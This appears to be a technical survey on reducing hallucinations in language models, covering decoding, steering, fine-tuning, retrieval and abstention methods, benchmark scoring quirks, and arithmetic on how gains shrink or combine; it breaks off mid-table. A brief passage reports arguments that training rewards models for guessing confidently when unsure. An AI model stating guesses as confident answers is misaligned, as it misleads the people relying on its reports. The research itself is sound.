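# Hallucination mitigation on stronger base models: whether gains shrink and whether they add up

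## Hallucination, the methods against it, and what makes a base model strong

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false, or that the source the model was given does not support. A statement can meet one of these conditions without the other. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A model that copies this name is faithful to the passage but wrong about the present, while a model that gives the newer name is right but unsupported by the passage. Researchers have proposed many methods for reducing hallucinations, and they usually introduce a method by its gain over a starting model, called the base model. The base model's score without the method is the baseline score, and the difference the method makes to that score is the gain in points.

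*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) changed how LLaMA-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, picks its next word. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 32.4 to 44.6 percent, a gain of about 12 points. This result doesn't show how much the method would help a better model, which probably starts well above 32 percent, or whether the 12 points would add to the gain from connecting a model to a search engine. The answers depend on what the method changes, what the test rewards, and in what respect the newer model is better.

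Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Several of the methods need access to a model's internal states, which developers of closed systems rarely give, so the findings may not hold for the frontier models of 2026.

### Choosing the next word differently

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and greedy decoding picks the most probable one. Decoding methods change how the token is picked without changing the trained model.

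Contrastive decoding runs a large model (the "expert") and a small one (the "amateur") side by side. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, reasoned that bad habits such as repetition are worse in small models, so whatever the amateur also likes deserves a markdown. Each candidate token $x_i$, given the text so far $x_{<i}$, gets the score

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

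Subtraction alone can favor very unlikely tokens. In one of their examples, the junk token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the expert and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the amateur. The difference in logarithms is 10.6, higher than for the correct continuation, "1961". So the method considers only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the expert's top choice. This filter also helps when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the contrast is almost zero, but no other token passes the filter.

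Li, Holtzman and colleagues developed contrastive decoding to produce fluent, coherent text. Later methods applied it to hallucination by changing the weaker prediction. Context-aware decoding uses the model's own prediction without the supplied passage, which favours words that depend on the passage. For models that read images, *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) uses the prediction from a distorted copy of the picture, and *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes related methods that remove the picture or insert a deceptive prompt.

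DoLa (short for "decoding by contrasting layers") finds its amateur inside the expert. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes its internal state through a stack of layers and turns the last layer's state into token probabilities. One can apply that final conversion to an earlier layer too and see what the model would have predicted had it stopped there. Chuang and colleagues noticed that "Seattle" kept a similar probability through the layers in one such example, while the correct "Olympia" gained probability only towards the top. DoLa therefore scores a token by

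$$\log \frac{q_N(x_t)}{q_M(x_t)}, \qquad M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \mathrm{JSD}\big(q_N \,\|\, q_j\big),$$

where $q_N$ is the last layer's prediction and $q_M$ that of the earlier layer, among a set of candidates $\mathcal{J}$, which differs most from it. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The method picks $M$ afresh at every token and keeps the plausibility filter. The experimenter still has to choose the set $\mathcal{J}$ on validation data, so DoLa is not quite free of tuning. There is a deeper worry, which Huang raises: probability that grows across the layers can reflect a fact coming through, or an increasingly confident mistake.

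Inference-time intervention (ITI) acts before there are any token probabilities to contrast. It is a form of activation steering, which changes a model's internal states while it runs. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs, each labeled true or false, and ran them through LLaMA-7B. They trained a probe for every attention head, one of the many small components that move information between positions in the text. Each probe was a simple linear classifier that used the head's output to predict whether a pair was true. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3 percent of pairs correctly when tested on pairs it had not been trained on.

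They then kept the $K$ best heads and, for each, estimated a "truthful" direction $\theta$, for instance the line from the average state on false answers to the average state on true ones. While the model writes, ITI pushes those heads along $\theta$:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_l^h\Big(\mathrm{Att}_l^h(P_l^h x_l) + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\Big).$$

Here $x_l$ is the state entering layer $l$, the matrices $P$ and $Q$ map into and out of head $h$, and $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the head's output along $\theta$. Every term except the last is part of the model's ordinary computation. Raising the strength $\alpha$ makes the model more truthful but somewhat less helpful.

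ITI is motivated by a reported gap between what a model "knows" and what it "tells". On TruthfulQA, probes that label answers as true or false are 40 points more accurate than LLaMA-7B's own answers. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, since random guessing gets a true-or-false label right half the time. ITI and DoLa both try to bring out a right answer that is already in the model, so neither can supply a fact the model never learned.

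### Retraining, retrieval, reasoning and silence

Factuality fine-tuning changes the model itself. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write several answers to the same request, such as ten short biographies of one person. An automatic procedure scored each answer for truth, either by checking its claims against Wikipedia or, with no outside source at all, by turning each claim into a question, sampling 20 answers and measuring how often the model agreed with itself. Every pair of answers with unequal scores then became a training example with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The training step is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It tracks how far training has shifted the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$, which is $s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it minimises

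$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before, $\beta$ a constant that governs how far the two may drift apart, and $\sigma$ in this formula the logistic function. In words, training makes winners more likely and losers less likely, relative to where the model began. A winning biography may contain errors all the same, and plain DPO reinforces those along with the rest. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses this by scoring sentence by sentence, so that the model learns only from the correct sentences of the winner and the incorrect ones of the loser.

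Retrieval gives the model something to read. The design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) has a retriever, which assigns a probability to each passage $z$ in a collection given the question $x$, and a generator, which writes the answer $y$ from question and passage together. In the simpler of its two versions the system sums over the top few passages:

$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z).$$

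Later systems often skip the sum and give the model all the passages together. Retrieval is the only family in this list that adds new facts while the model is answering, but it also adds any errors in the passages.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, and self-critique asks it to review its draft. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), the model drafts a response, lists questions that would expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and then rewrites the draft using the answers. The same model performs all four steps, so if it has learned a wrong date, it may well repeat that date when it checks itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this concern about specialised fields such as engineering.

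Abstention is declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. In its plainest form it needs only a measure of confidence and a threshold below which the model stays silent. It can also enter the choice of each token. A method called contrastive decoding with abstention, which Huang's review covers, blends three sets of token scores:

$$z_t = w^p z^p + w^c z^c + (1 - w^p - w^c)\, z^a.$$

The scores $z^p$ come from the model's memory alone, $z^c$ from a prompt that includes the passage, and $z^a$ from a prompt that tells the model to abstain. When confidence in both memory and passage is low, the weights $w^p$ and $w^c$ shrink and $z^a$ has the most influence on the output.

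### What the tests reward

The DoLa and ITI papers both use TruthfulQA as a test. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, so that some people would get them wrong because of a popular misconception. They wanted questions where imitating human text leads to a falsehood, and they dropped draft questions that GPT-3, the leading model of the time, consistently got right.

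Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. By this definition "No comment" is truthful, and a model that gave that answer to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also judged whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduces the uncertainty the question raised. Most later work reports the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, called the true-and-informative score. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a human participant scored 87 percent on this measure and the best model of 2021 scored 21 percent.

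The DoLa experiments score each answer for truth and information, and the joint score counts only answers that pass both. When asked about the effects of red shoes, plain LLaMA-33B replied that it had no comment, which scored 1 for truth and 0 for information. With DoLa it said that red shoes make it harder to hide, which scored 0 and 1, so both answers fail the joint score. Across all questions, plain LLaMA-33B was true 62.5 percent of the time and informative 69.0 percent. If the two were independent, about 43 percent of its answers would be both, but the reported joint score is 31.7 percent. Nearly half of its true answers were therefore uninformative, and a method can change the truth score substantially just by changing how often the model declines to answer.

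Human judges are expensive, so most papers use a language model that Lin and colleagues trained to imitate human judgements, or a successor to it. Li, Patel and colleagues checked one such judge against a blind human reading and found that the judge slightly overrated truth and underrated informativeness, but they saw no sign that it favoured any method.

The multiple-choice scores do not use the judge. Each question comes with true and false reference answers, and the experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. Papers define the scores MC1, MC2 and MC3 differently. In an invented example, a question has two true answers, with probabilities 0.30 (the designated best answer) and 0.10, and two false ones, with probabilities 0.20 and 0.15. The table applies the definitions in *CHAIR* (2025), which are close to the original practice, and those in *Quantized but Deceptive?*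 (2025) to this example.

| Score | Definition in *CHAIR* | Result | Definition in *Quantized but Deceptive?* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Best true answer beats every false one | 1 | Same | 1 |
| MC2 | Share of total probability on true answers | 0.53 | True answers together outweigh false ones | 1 |
| MC3 | Share of true answers that beat every false one | 0.50 | Every true answer beats every false one | 0 |

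*Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (2025) uses "MC2" for yet another measure, how closely a freely written answer resembles the reference answers. Comparing MC2 gains between papers is therefore risky without checking the definitions.

None of these scores gives the model a way to abstain. The multiple-choice version can also be gamed. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6 percent on it without seeing the question, because the wrong options can be recognized on their own. The benchmark's makers responded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Models scored about the same on both versions, so they probably had not been exploiting the flaw much. The new version can also be gamed without the question. *judging by the cover* describes a simple statistical model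 that separates the new version's true answers from its false ones using six surface cues, including length, hedging and the number of negations.

HaluEval, which TurnTrout also advises against, mostly tests whether a model can tell if a text it is shown contains a hallucination. A model that detects errors well may still make many of its own. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions with short answers, which are usually scored by matching them against a list of accepted answers. Under that scoring, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer, whereas TruthfulQA's truth score gives it the same credit as a true one.

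FActScore evaluates longer text by breaking a biography into atomic claims ("Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951") and reporting the fraction that Wikipedia supports. A model can raise that fraction by writing less and making only safe claims, so Tian and colleagues count correct and incorrect claims separately and check whether correct claims increase while incorrect ones decrease.

For models that describe images, the common worry is object hallucination, which means mentioning things that are not in the picture. POPE tests for this with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, including objects that often appear in similar scenes but are missing from this one. CHAIR (unrelated to the 2025 paper of that name) is the share of objects mentioned in a model's caption that are not in the picture. Lower is better, and short captions have an advantage here too.

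### Four senses of "strong"

A "stronger" model can mean one that has more parameters, has been tuned to follow instructions, stores more facts, or is better at declining to answer when it would be wrong. These properties tend to improve together from one generation of models to the next, but any of them can change without the others.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of a model's strength, but its link to truthfulness has been loose from the start. In 2021, Lin and colleagues found that the largest model in a family was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The larger model had learned more, including superstitions, and was also more informative. This pattern has since faded. A later post by the benchmark's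 makers reports that the highest scorers are now often the most capable models overall, and that scores seem to improve with scale even before any tuning.

Instruction tuning changes a model's behaviour without changing its size. A pretrained-only model has learned only to predict text, so it may continue a question the way some web page would, including any myths. An instruction-tuned model is trained further, on example conversations and often on human ratings, to respond as an assistant. Alpaca and Vicuna, which appear in the ITI experiments, are both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, with the same number of parameters and presumably much the same facts stored in them.

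TruthfulQA's makers say that a model's score depends on both its background knowledge and its "truthful orientation", roughly a disposition to give the literal truth when asked. Pretrained-only models score well below chat models that match them on general tests of ability, and the makers attribute the difference to tuning. Many papers from 2023 started from pretrained-only LLaMA, so a method that raised LLaMA's score may have added some of the orientation that tuning would have supplied anyway.

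Ordinary scores don't clearly separate a model that knows more facts from one that is better at recognizing what it doesn't know. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. For example, suppose one model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while another answers 55, gets 50 right and declines the other 45. The first would count as the stronger base model if the test measured accuracy, 60 percent against 50. The second would count as stronger if the test measured attempted accuracy (the share correct among the questions a model tried), 91 percent against 60, and it would make 5 false statements instead of 40.

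Deciding well when to abstain also requires discrimination, which means having higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Calibration, the property that answers given with 60 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, is not enough. A model that attaches 60 percent confidence to every answer and is right on 60 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose which answers to withhold. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

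Yona and colleagues find AUROC values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in the literature on realistic factual questions. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent meant discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. Models' unprompted hedges are an even poorer guide to whether an answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), three quarters of wrong answers carried no hedge, and hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

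This kind of judgement may lag partly because so little rewards it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and evaluation reward models for guessing, much as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards students for it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most cited benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, that give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and adds that human raters often prefer confident answers. If that is right, the tuning that improves a model's orientation can also teach it to answer confidently when it is unsure.

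A baseline score combines these ingredients, and different methods depend on different ones. ITI and DoLa depend on facts that the model has stored but fails to state, retrieval supplies facts that it lacks, and abstention is only as good as the model's discrimination. The same method could therefore improve two models by quite different amounts, even if both start at 60 on TruthfulQA.

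## What arithmetic predicts about shrinking and adding gains

A model that already scores 90 percent on TruthfulQA can't gain the 12 points that DoLa added to LLaMA-13B's score, because only 10 are left. Gains must therefore shrink somewhat as base scores approach 100 percent, and a few simple formulas predict by how much. Similar formulas predict the combined gain from two methods if neither affects the other.

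### Fixes and harms

A method that changes a model's answers turns some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. Let $e$ be the base model's error rate. The fix rate $f$ is the share of wrong answers that the method makes right, and the harm rate $h$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Then

$$\text{gain} = e f - (1-e)\,h.$$

The table applies this to a method with a fix rate of 30 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent.

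| Base error rate | Points from fixes | Points lost to harms | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21.0 | 1.5 | +19.5 |
| 30% | 9.0 | 3.5 | +5.5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The method works equally well in all three rows, but the better models have fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The gain is zero when $e = h/(f+h)$, about 14 percent here, and below this error rate the method makes the model worse. Each one-point drop in the base model's error rate reduces the gain by $f + h$, or 0.35 points.

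You can't work out a method's break-even point from its gain on one model. At an error rate of 70 percent, a method that fixed 27.9 percent of errors and did no harm would gain 19.5 points, the same as the method in the table. At an error rate of 10 percent, it would gain 2.8 points, while the method in the table loses 1.5. A paper that reports only the scores before and after therefore leaves out the harm rate, which matters most for a strong model.

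Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived the same formula for self-correction, in which a model revises its own answers without outside help. Their "critique score" is the fix rate, and their "confidence level" is one minus the harm rate. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) splits both rates into two factors for methods that revise only the answers they flag as doubtful. The fix rate is the share of wrong answers flagged times the share of those corrected, and the harm rate is the share of right answers flagged times the share of those made wrong. A method that flags 60 percent of wrong answers and corrects half of them has a fix rate of 30 percent. If it also flags 5 percent of right answers and makes all of them wrong, its harm rate is 5 percent, as in the table.

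The harm rate also depends on the test. On an open-ended question, replacing a right answer nearly always produces a wrong one. On a question with four options, a random new choice is right a quarter of the time, so the same false alarms would produce a harm rate of 3.75 percent and lower the break-even error rate from 14 percent to 11 percent. A method could therefore help a model with a 12 percent error rate on a multiple-choice test but hurt it on an open-ended test with the same error rate. *The Calibration Floor* also separates changes in content from changes in format, since an apparent fix may be an answer that was already right but was marked wrong the first time because of its format.

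Abstention fits the formula less well because "I don't know" is neither a right answer nor a hallucination. For abstention methods, it is better to keep separate counts of the false statements avoided and the right answers lost.

### Points, proportions and odds

Whether a gain has shrunk can depend on the measure. The relative error reduction is the fall in the error rate as a share of the original error rate. The odds of an error are the error rate $e$ divided by the rate of right answers, $e/(1-e)$, and the odds ratio compares these odds with and without the method. DoLa raised LLaMA-13B's score from 32.4 to 44.6 percent, which is a gain of 12.2 points, a relative error reduction of 18 percent and an odds ratio of 0.60. These three measures lead to different predictions for a better model.

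| If this stays the same | Score from a baseline of 60% | Score from a baseline of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in points | 72.2% | 102.2% (impossible) |
| Relative error reduction | 67.2% | 91.8% |
| Odds ratio | 71.6% | 93.8% |

Measured another way, DoLa gave LLaMA-13B 38 percent more good answers, since 44.6 is 1.38 times 32.4. That sounds much more impressive than 18 percent fewer bad answers, but the figure has to fall as the baseline rises, because a model that already gives good answers 90 percent of the time can give at most 11 percent more.

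A method's effect can shrink by one measure and grow by another as the base model gets stronger. Suppose a method halves the odds of an error, which lowers a weak model's error rate from 40 to 25 percent and a strong model's from 10 to 5.3 percent. The absolute gain is smaller for the strong model (4.7 points against 15), but the relative error reduction is larger (47 percent against 37.5), and the odds ratio is 0.5 for both. If the method instead halves both models' error rates, the relative error reduction is the same for both, but the odds ratio indicates a weaker effect on the strong model (0.47 against 0.38, where 1 means no effect).

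A gain in points is the number of false statements the method prevents per hundred questions, so it is the natural measure for deciding whether the method is worth using. The relative error reduction better shows whether the method still works. With no harm, it equals the fix rate, so it stays constant if the method keeps fixing the same share of errors. With any harm, it falls as the base model improves. In the earlier example of a 30 percent fix rate and a 5 percent harm rate, it falls from 28 percent to 18 percent and then to minus 15 percent.

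Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in treatments that help some patients more than others. Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, say that medicine usually assumes a constant relative risk, so the patients at highest risk benefit most in absolute terms. Under that assumption, risk under treatment plotted against baseline risk is a straight line, while a constant odds ratio gives a curve. They note that neither assumption had a theoretical basis. Their own model, which allows a treatment to do both good and harm, predicts the largest benefit for patients at moderate risk. For language models, a constant odds ratio also puts the largest gain at a intermediate error rate. If a method halves the odds of an error, the gain in percentage points peaks when the base model's error rate is about 59 percent.

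Harm from treatment complicates the medical case in the same way. *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* recommends that major trials report both absolute and relative benefit by baseline risk, and warns that even a small amount of harm can make the relative benefit vary with baseline risk too. In a simulation in *Multivariable risk prediction can greatly enhance the statistical power*, the benefit disappears for patients whose risk before treatment is 3 percent, which corresponds to the break-even error rate. No measure is generally accepted. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, note that researchers often consider differences in points less stable across studies than ratios, but that others dispute the arguments for this view.

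### Why a stronger model may have different rates

The arithmetic so far holds $f$ and $h$ fixed as the base model improves, but in practice both may change. A better model has probably stopped making the easiest errors, so the remaining ones could be harder to fix. It may also be more confident in its right answers, which would make them harder to spoil.

A formula with fixed rates can get even the sign of the gain wrong, as Yang and colleagues' data on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show. They asked each model the question again and compared its two answers. Llama3-8B had a fix rate of 45 percent and a harm rate of 8.3 percent, and its accuracy rose from 71.0 to 78.1 percent. With those rates, the larger Llama3-70B, which started at 90.7 percent, would have lost over 3 points. It gained 2 instead, mainly because its harm rate was only 2.7 percent. GPT-4 Turbo started at 93.6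 percent and lost 1.5 points. These numbers come from 2024 models making reasoning errors, so they don't carry over to factual hallucinations.

The strength of the intervention also changes both rates. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B one prompt that encouraged it to look for mistakes and another that encouraged confidence in correct answers. Averaged over three tests, the critical prompt had a fix rate of 49 percent and a harm rate of 32 percent, while the confident prompt had a fix rate of 15 percent and a harm rate of 4 percent. If these rates held for other models, at an error rate of 60 percent the critical prompt would gain 16 points and the confident one 7. At an error rate of 30 percent, the critical prompt would lose 8 points and the confident one would gain about 2. A setting chosen on a weak model may therefore be too aggressive for a strong one, and some of the shrinking could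 come from keeping the old setting.

The kind of error matters too. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) separated errors a model makes because it doesn't know the answer from errors it makes despite knowing it. For each question, they collected six answers from each of three models (Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B), one by greedy decoding and five by random sampling. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were correct, and as not knowing it if none was. On TriviaQA, the models knew roughly 66 percent of the answers and didn't know roughly 30 percent. On Natural Questions, a harder set of factual questions, the shares were roughly 31 and 62 percent.

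To produce errors despite knowledge, they asked the models the known questions again with different prompts. Some prompts asked for accurate answers, some imitated a hesitant or chatty user, and one, with spelling mistakes, described a student who only needed to pass a test. Depending on the model and the prompt, the models answered 4 to 6 percent of the known questions incorrectly on TriviaQA and 7 to 14 percent on Natural Questions. Even prompts that asked for the truth caused errors. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses.

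Simhi and colleagues then steered 48 attention heads in each model, much as in inference-time intervention, but with a separate direction for each kind of error. The ranges below cover all three models and four groups of prompts.

| Test | Errors from ignorance that steering fixed | Errors despite knowledge that steering fixed |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 4.7–7.5% | 13.4–21.2% |
| Natural Questions | 2.2–6.9% | 7.3–23.2% |

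Steering was usually two to four times as effective at fixing errors when the model knew the answer, which fits the idea that it brings out stored facts but cannot add new ones. It still failed to fix more than three quarters of the errors made despite knowing the answer. It also fixed a few errors that seemed to come from ignorance, perhaps because six attempts aren't always enough to reveal what a model knows. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can store a fact and still consistently fail to state it. Steering preserved 93 to 99 percent of right answers, so its harm rate was about 1 to 7 percent.

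A model's overall fix rate therefore depends on its mix of errors. Suppose steering fixes 6 percent of errors made from ignorance and 18 percent of errors made despite knowledge, and the harm rate is 2 percent. If the two kinds are equally common, the overall fix rate is 12 percent and the break-even error rate is 14 percent. If only a tenth of the errors are made despite knowledge, the fix rate drops to about 7 percent and the break-even error rate rises to 22 percent.

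Steering could fix a larger or smaller share of a stronger model's errors, depending on how the model became stronger. Storing more facts removes errors caused by missing knowledge, so a larger share of the remaining errors involve facts the model has stored, and steering should fix a larger share of them. Instruction tuning may remove errors on stored facts, which would leave a smaller share for steering to fix. *HACK* doesn't show which effect is larger, because it doesn't compare steering on weaker and stronger models, and it uses prompts designed to cause errors that might be less common in ordinary use.

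Confidence also affects how well abstention works. Simhi and colleagues found that models were highly confident in 9 to 43 percent of the errors they made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the test and the measure of confidence. Abstention methods based on confidence did much worse on these errors than on errors in general. Instruction tuning may add to the problem. About a fifth of errors had confidence of at least 0.5 in the pretrained-only Mistral, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version. A threshold that catches most errors in one model could therefore miss many in the other, even if both have the same error rate.

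### Adding a second method

Stacking two methods raises the same issue, because the second method starts from a model the first has already improved. Suppose each method alone halves a 40 percent error rate and does no harm. There are three common ways to predict their combined effect.

| Prediction | Errors left | What the second method contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Add the gains in points | 0% | 20 points |
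| Multiply the shares of errors that remain | 10% | 10 points |
| Add the changes in log-odds | 8.6% | 11.4 points |

Suppose a model has a 40 percent error rate and two methods each halve it when used alone. Adding points assumes that the second method prevents as many errors after the first as it would alone. This predicts no errors with both methods, and an impossible error rate of minus 20 percent with a third method of the same kind. Multiplying the remaining shares gives the independence prediction, in which each method removes its usual share of whatever errors remain. If $e$ is the error rate with neither method, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the rates with each alone, the predicted rate with both is $e_1 e_2 / e$, or 10 percent here. Because log-odds are logarithms of the odds, adding changes in log-odds is the same as multiplying odds ratios. Each method multiplies the odds of an error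 by 0.375, so the predicted error rate with both is 8.6 percent.

For weak methods, the predictions are hard to tell apart. If two methods each lower a 10 percent error rate to 9 percent on their own, adding the gains in points predicts 8 percent for the combination, and the other two predictions are about 8.1 percent. On the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, the standard error of a score in this range is about 1 point, so an experiment would need far more questions to show which prediction is right. Strong methods and a base model that makes many errors provide a better test of whether gains add up.

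Pharmacologists call the independence prediction Bliss independence. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* traces it to an example of two poisons that may attack different vital systems of the same organism. The share of organisms that survive both poisons would be the share that survive the first times the share that survive the second. Likewise, the share of hallucination errors that remain after using both methods would be the product of the shares that remain after using each method alone.

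Bliss also considered the possibility that organisms sensitive to one poison tend to be sensitive to the other. Vakil and Trappe (2019), in *Drug Combinations*, express this with a correlation $r$. In terms of fix rates, with method 1 the stronger of the two, the error rate with both is

$$e\,(1-f_1)\,\big(1-f_2(1-r)\big).$$

This is the independence prediction when $r = 0$. When $r = 1$, the second method contributes nothing, because it only fixes errors the first has already fixed. In the example with a 40 percent error rate, a correlation of 0.5 would leave 15 percent errors, halfway between the 10 percent expected under independence and the 20 percent left after using only the first method.

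The two kinds of error that *HACK* distinguishes could produce such correlations. Suppose a model has a 40 percent error rate, with half the errors coming from ignorance and half occurring despite knowledge. Retrieval fixes 80 percent of the first kind and 20 percent of the second, and a steering method does the reverse, so each halves the errors overall. If the two methods act independently within each kind, together they leave an error rate of 6.4 percent, below the independence prediction of 10 percent. If both methods instead fix 80 percent of the errors despite knowledge and 20 percent of those from ignorance, they leave 13.6 percent. So even when neither method affects how well the other works, their combined result can beat the independence prediction if they target different errors, or fall short of it if they target the same ones.

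When two drugs act on the same target, pharmacologists often use a different rule, Loewe additivity, which treats the second drug as an extra dose of the first. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* notes that this rule was meant for such drugs, while Bliss independence was meant for drugs with different targets. Under Loewe additivity, if full doses of the two drugs are equally effective, half a dose of each should together have the same effect as a full dose of either. Two steering methods that push a model in nearly the same direction might be better understood this way. Their combination should then be compared with one of the methods at a higher strength, since the second may add nothing that a stronger push wouldn't.

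Harm further reduces the gain from stacking methods. With a fix rate of 30 percent and a harm rate of 5 percent, the first method lowers a 40 percent error rate to 31 percent, a gain of 9 points. A second method with the same rates lowers it to about 25 percent, a gain of 5.9 points. More methods with these rates would bring the error rate closer to the break-even point of 14 percent, but never below it.

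In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this limit for a model that corrects itself repeatedly. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy converges to $f/(f+h)$ from any starting point, so a model that starts above this level gets worse. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, on eight models and eight tests. The predictions closely matched the measured curves, and changing the starting accuracy did not change the final accuracy. The result applies only loosely to stacking different methods, because their rates differ, but it suggests that adding methods with even modest harm rates will eventually stop helping.

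### A false correlation from noise

Gains can appear to shrink even when they don't depend on the baseline. Every measured score contains some noise, such as from the choice of questions or random sampling. If the baseline score comes out 2 points too low by chance, the gain comes out 2 points too high. Across many models, this makes low baselines go with large gains.

*Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) describes how this misled medical researchers. Many trials of blood pressure drugs found larger reductions in patients who started with higher blood pressure, and researchers concluded that the drugs were more potent in these patients. The association disappeared under more suitable statistical methods. Even when the scores before and after are unrelated random numbers with the same spread, the correlation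 between the baseline and the change is $-1/\sqrt{2}$, or about −0.71.

How much this matters for language models depends on how different the models are. If the true gain is the same for every model and the noise in the two scores is independent, a straight line through the data has an expected slope of

$$-\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the noise and $\tau$ is the spread of the models' true baselines. For a model that scores 60 percent on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, $\sigma$ is about 1.7 points. If the true baselines have a spread of 10 points, the false slope is only −0.03, far less than the real slope of −0.35 in the example with a 30 percent fix rate and a 5 percent harm rate. If the spread is 2 points, the false slope is −0.42. Noise alone could then produce as much apparent shrinking among a handful of similar models as a real effect would,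 but it could hardly explain a large drop in the gain between a model at 30 percent and one at 80.

The artefact is usually smaller than this when researchers use the same questions before and after applying the method, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Other problems with the baseline don't cancel as easily. If a bad prompt lowers a model's baseline score and the method happens to correct for it, the model looks weak and the gain looks large, even though a better prompt would have raised the baseline without the method.

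A related problem arises when the method brings all the models close to the maximum score. *Recovery after stroke* shows that when patients' scores vary much less after recovery than before it, the correlation between baseline and improvement approaches −1, almost regardless of how the two sets of scores are related. Any method that brings every model to about 95 percent on a nearly too easy test will produce the same pattern. The stronger models' gains really are smaller, but the correlation results from the test's ceiling and is little evidence of how the method works.

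Noise also affects fix and harm rates. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, a wrong answer has a 50 percent chance of becoming right on a second attempt without any mitigation, and a right answer has the same chance of becoming wrong. With random sampling, some of the apparent fixes and harms are therefore answers that would have changed anyway. Requiring six consistent answers, as Simhi and colleagues did, excludes most such questions, but most evaluations record only one answer per question.

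## What the inventors of the methods found across model sizes

If a method keeps fixing the same share of errors and does little harm, its gain in points should shrink as the base model improves. Several of the papers that introduced the methods report results for more than one model, which allows a first check of this prediction. The earliest are from 2023, and all use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't cover the frontier models of 2026.

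### DoLa from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Chuang and colleagues ran DoLa on four sizes of LLaMA. The table shows TruthfulQA percentages without and with DoLa. The last column can be calculated from the two before it if every "no comment" counts as true, as it does under the benchmark's rules.

| Model | True and informative | True | "No comment" | True, among questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
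| LLaMA-7B | 26.9 → 40.8 | 30.4 → 42.1 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 28.3 → 41.8 |
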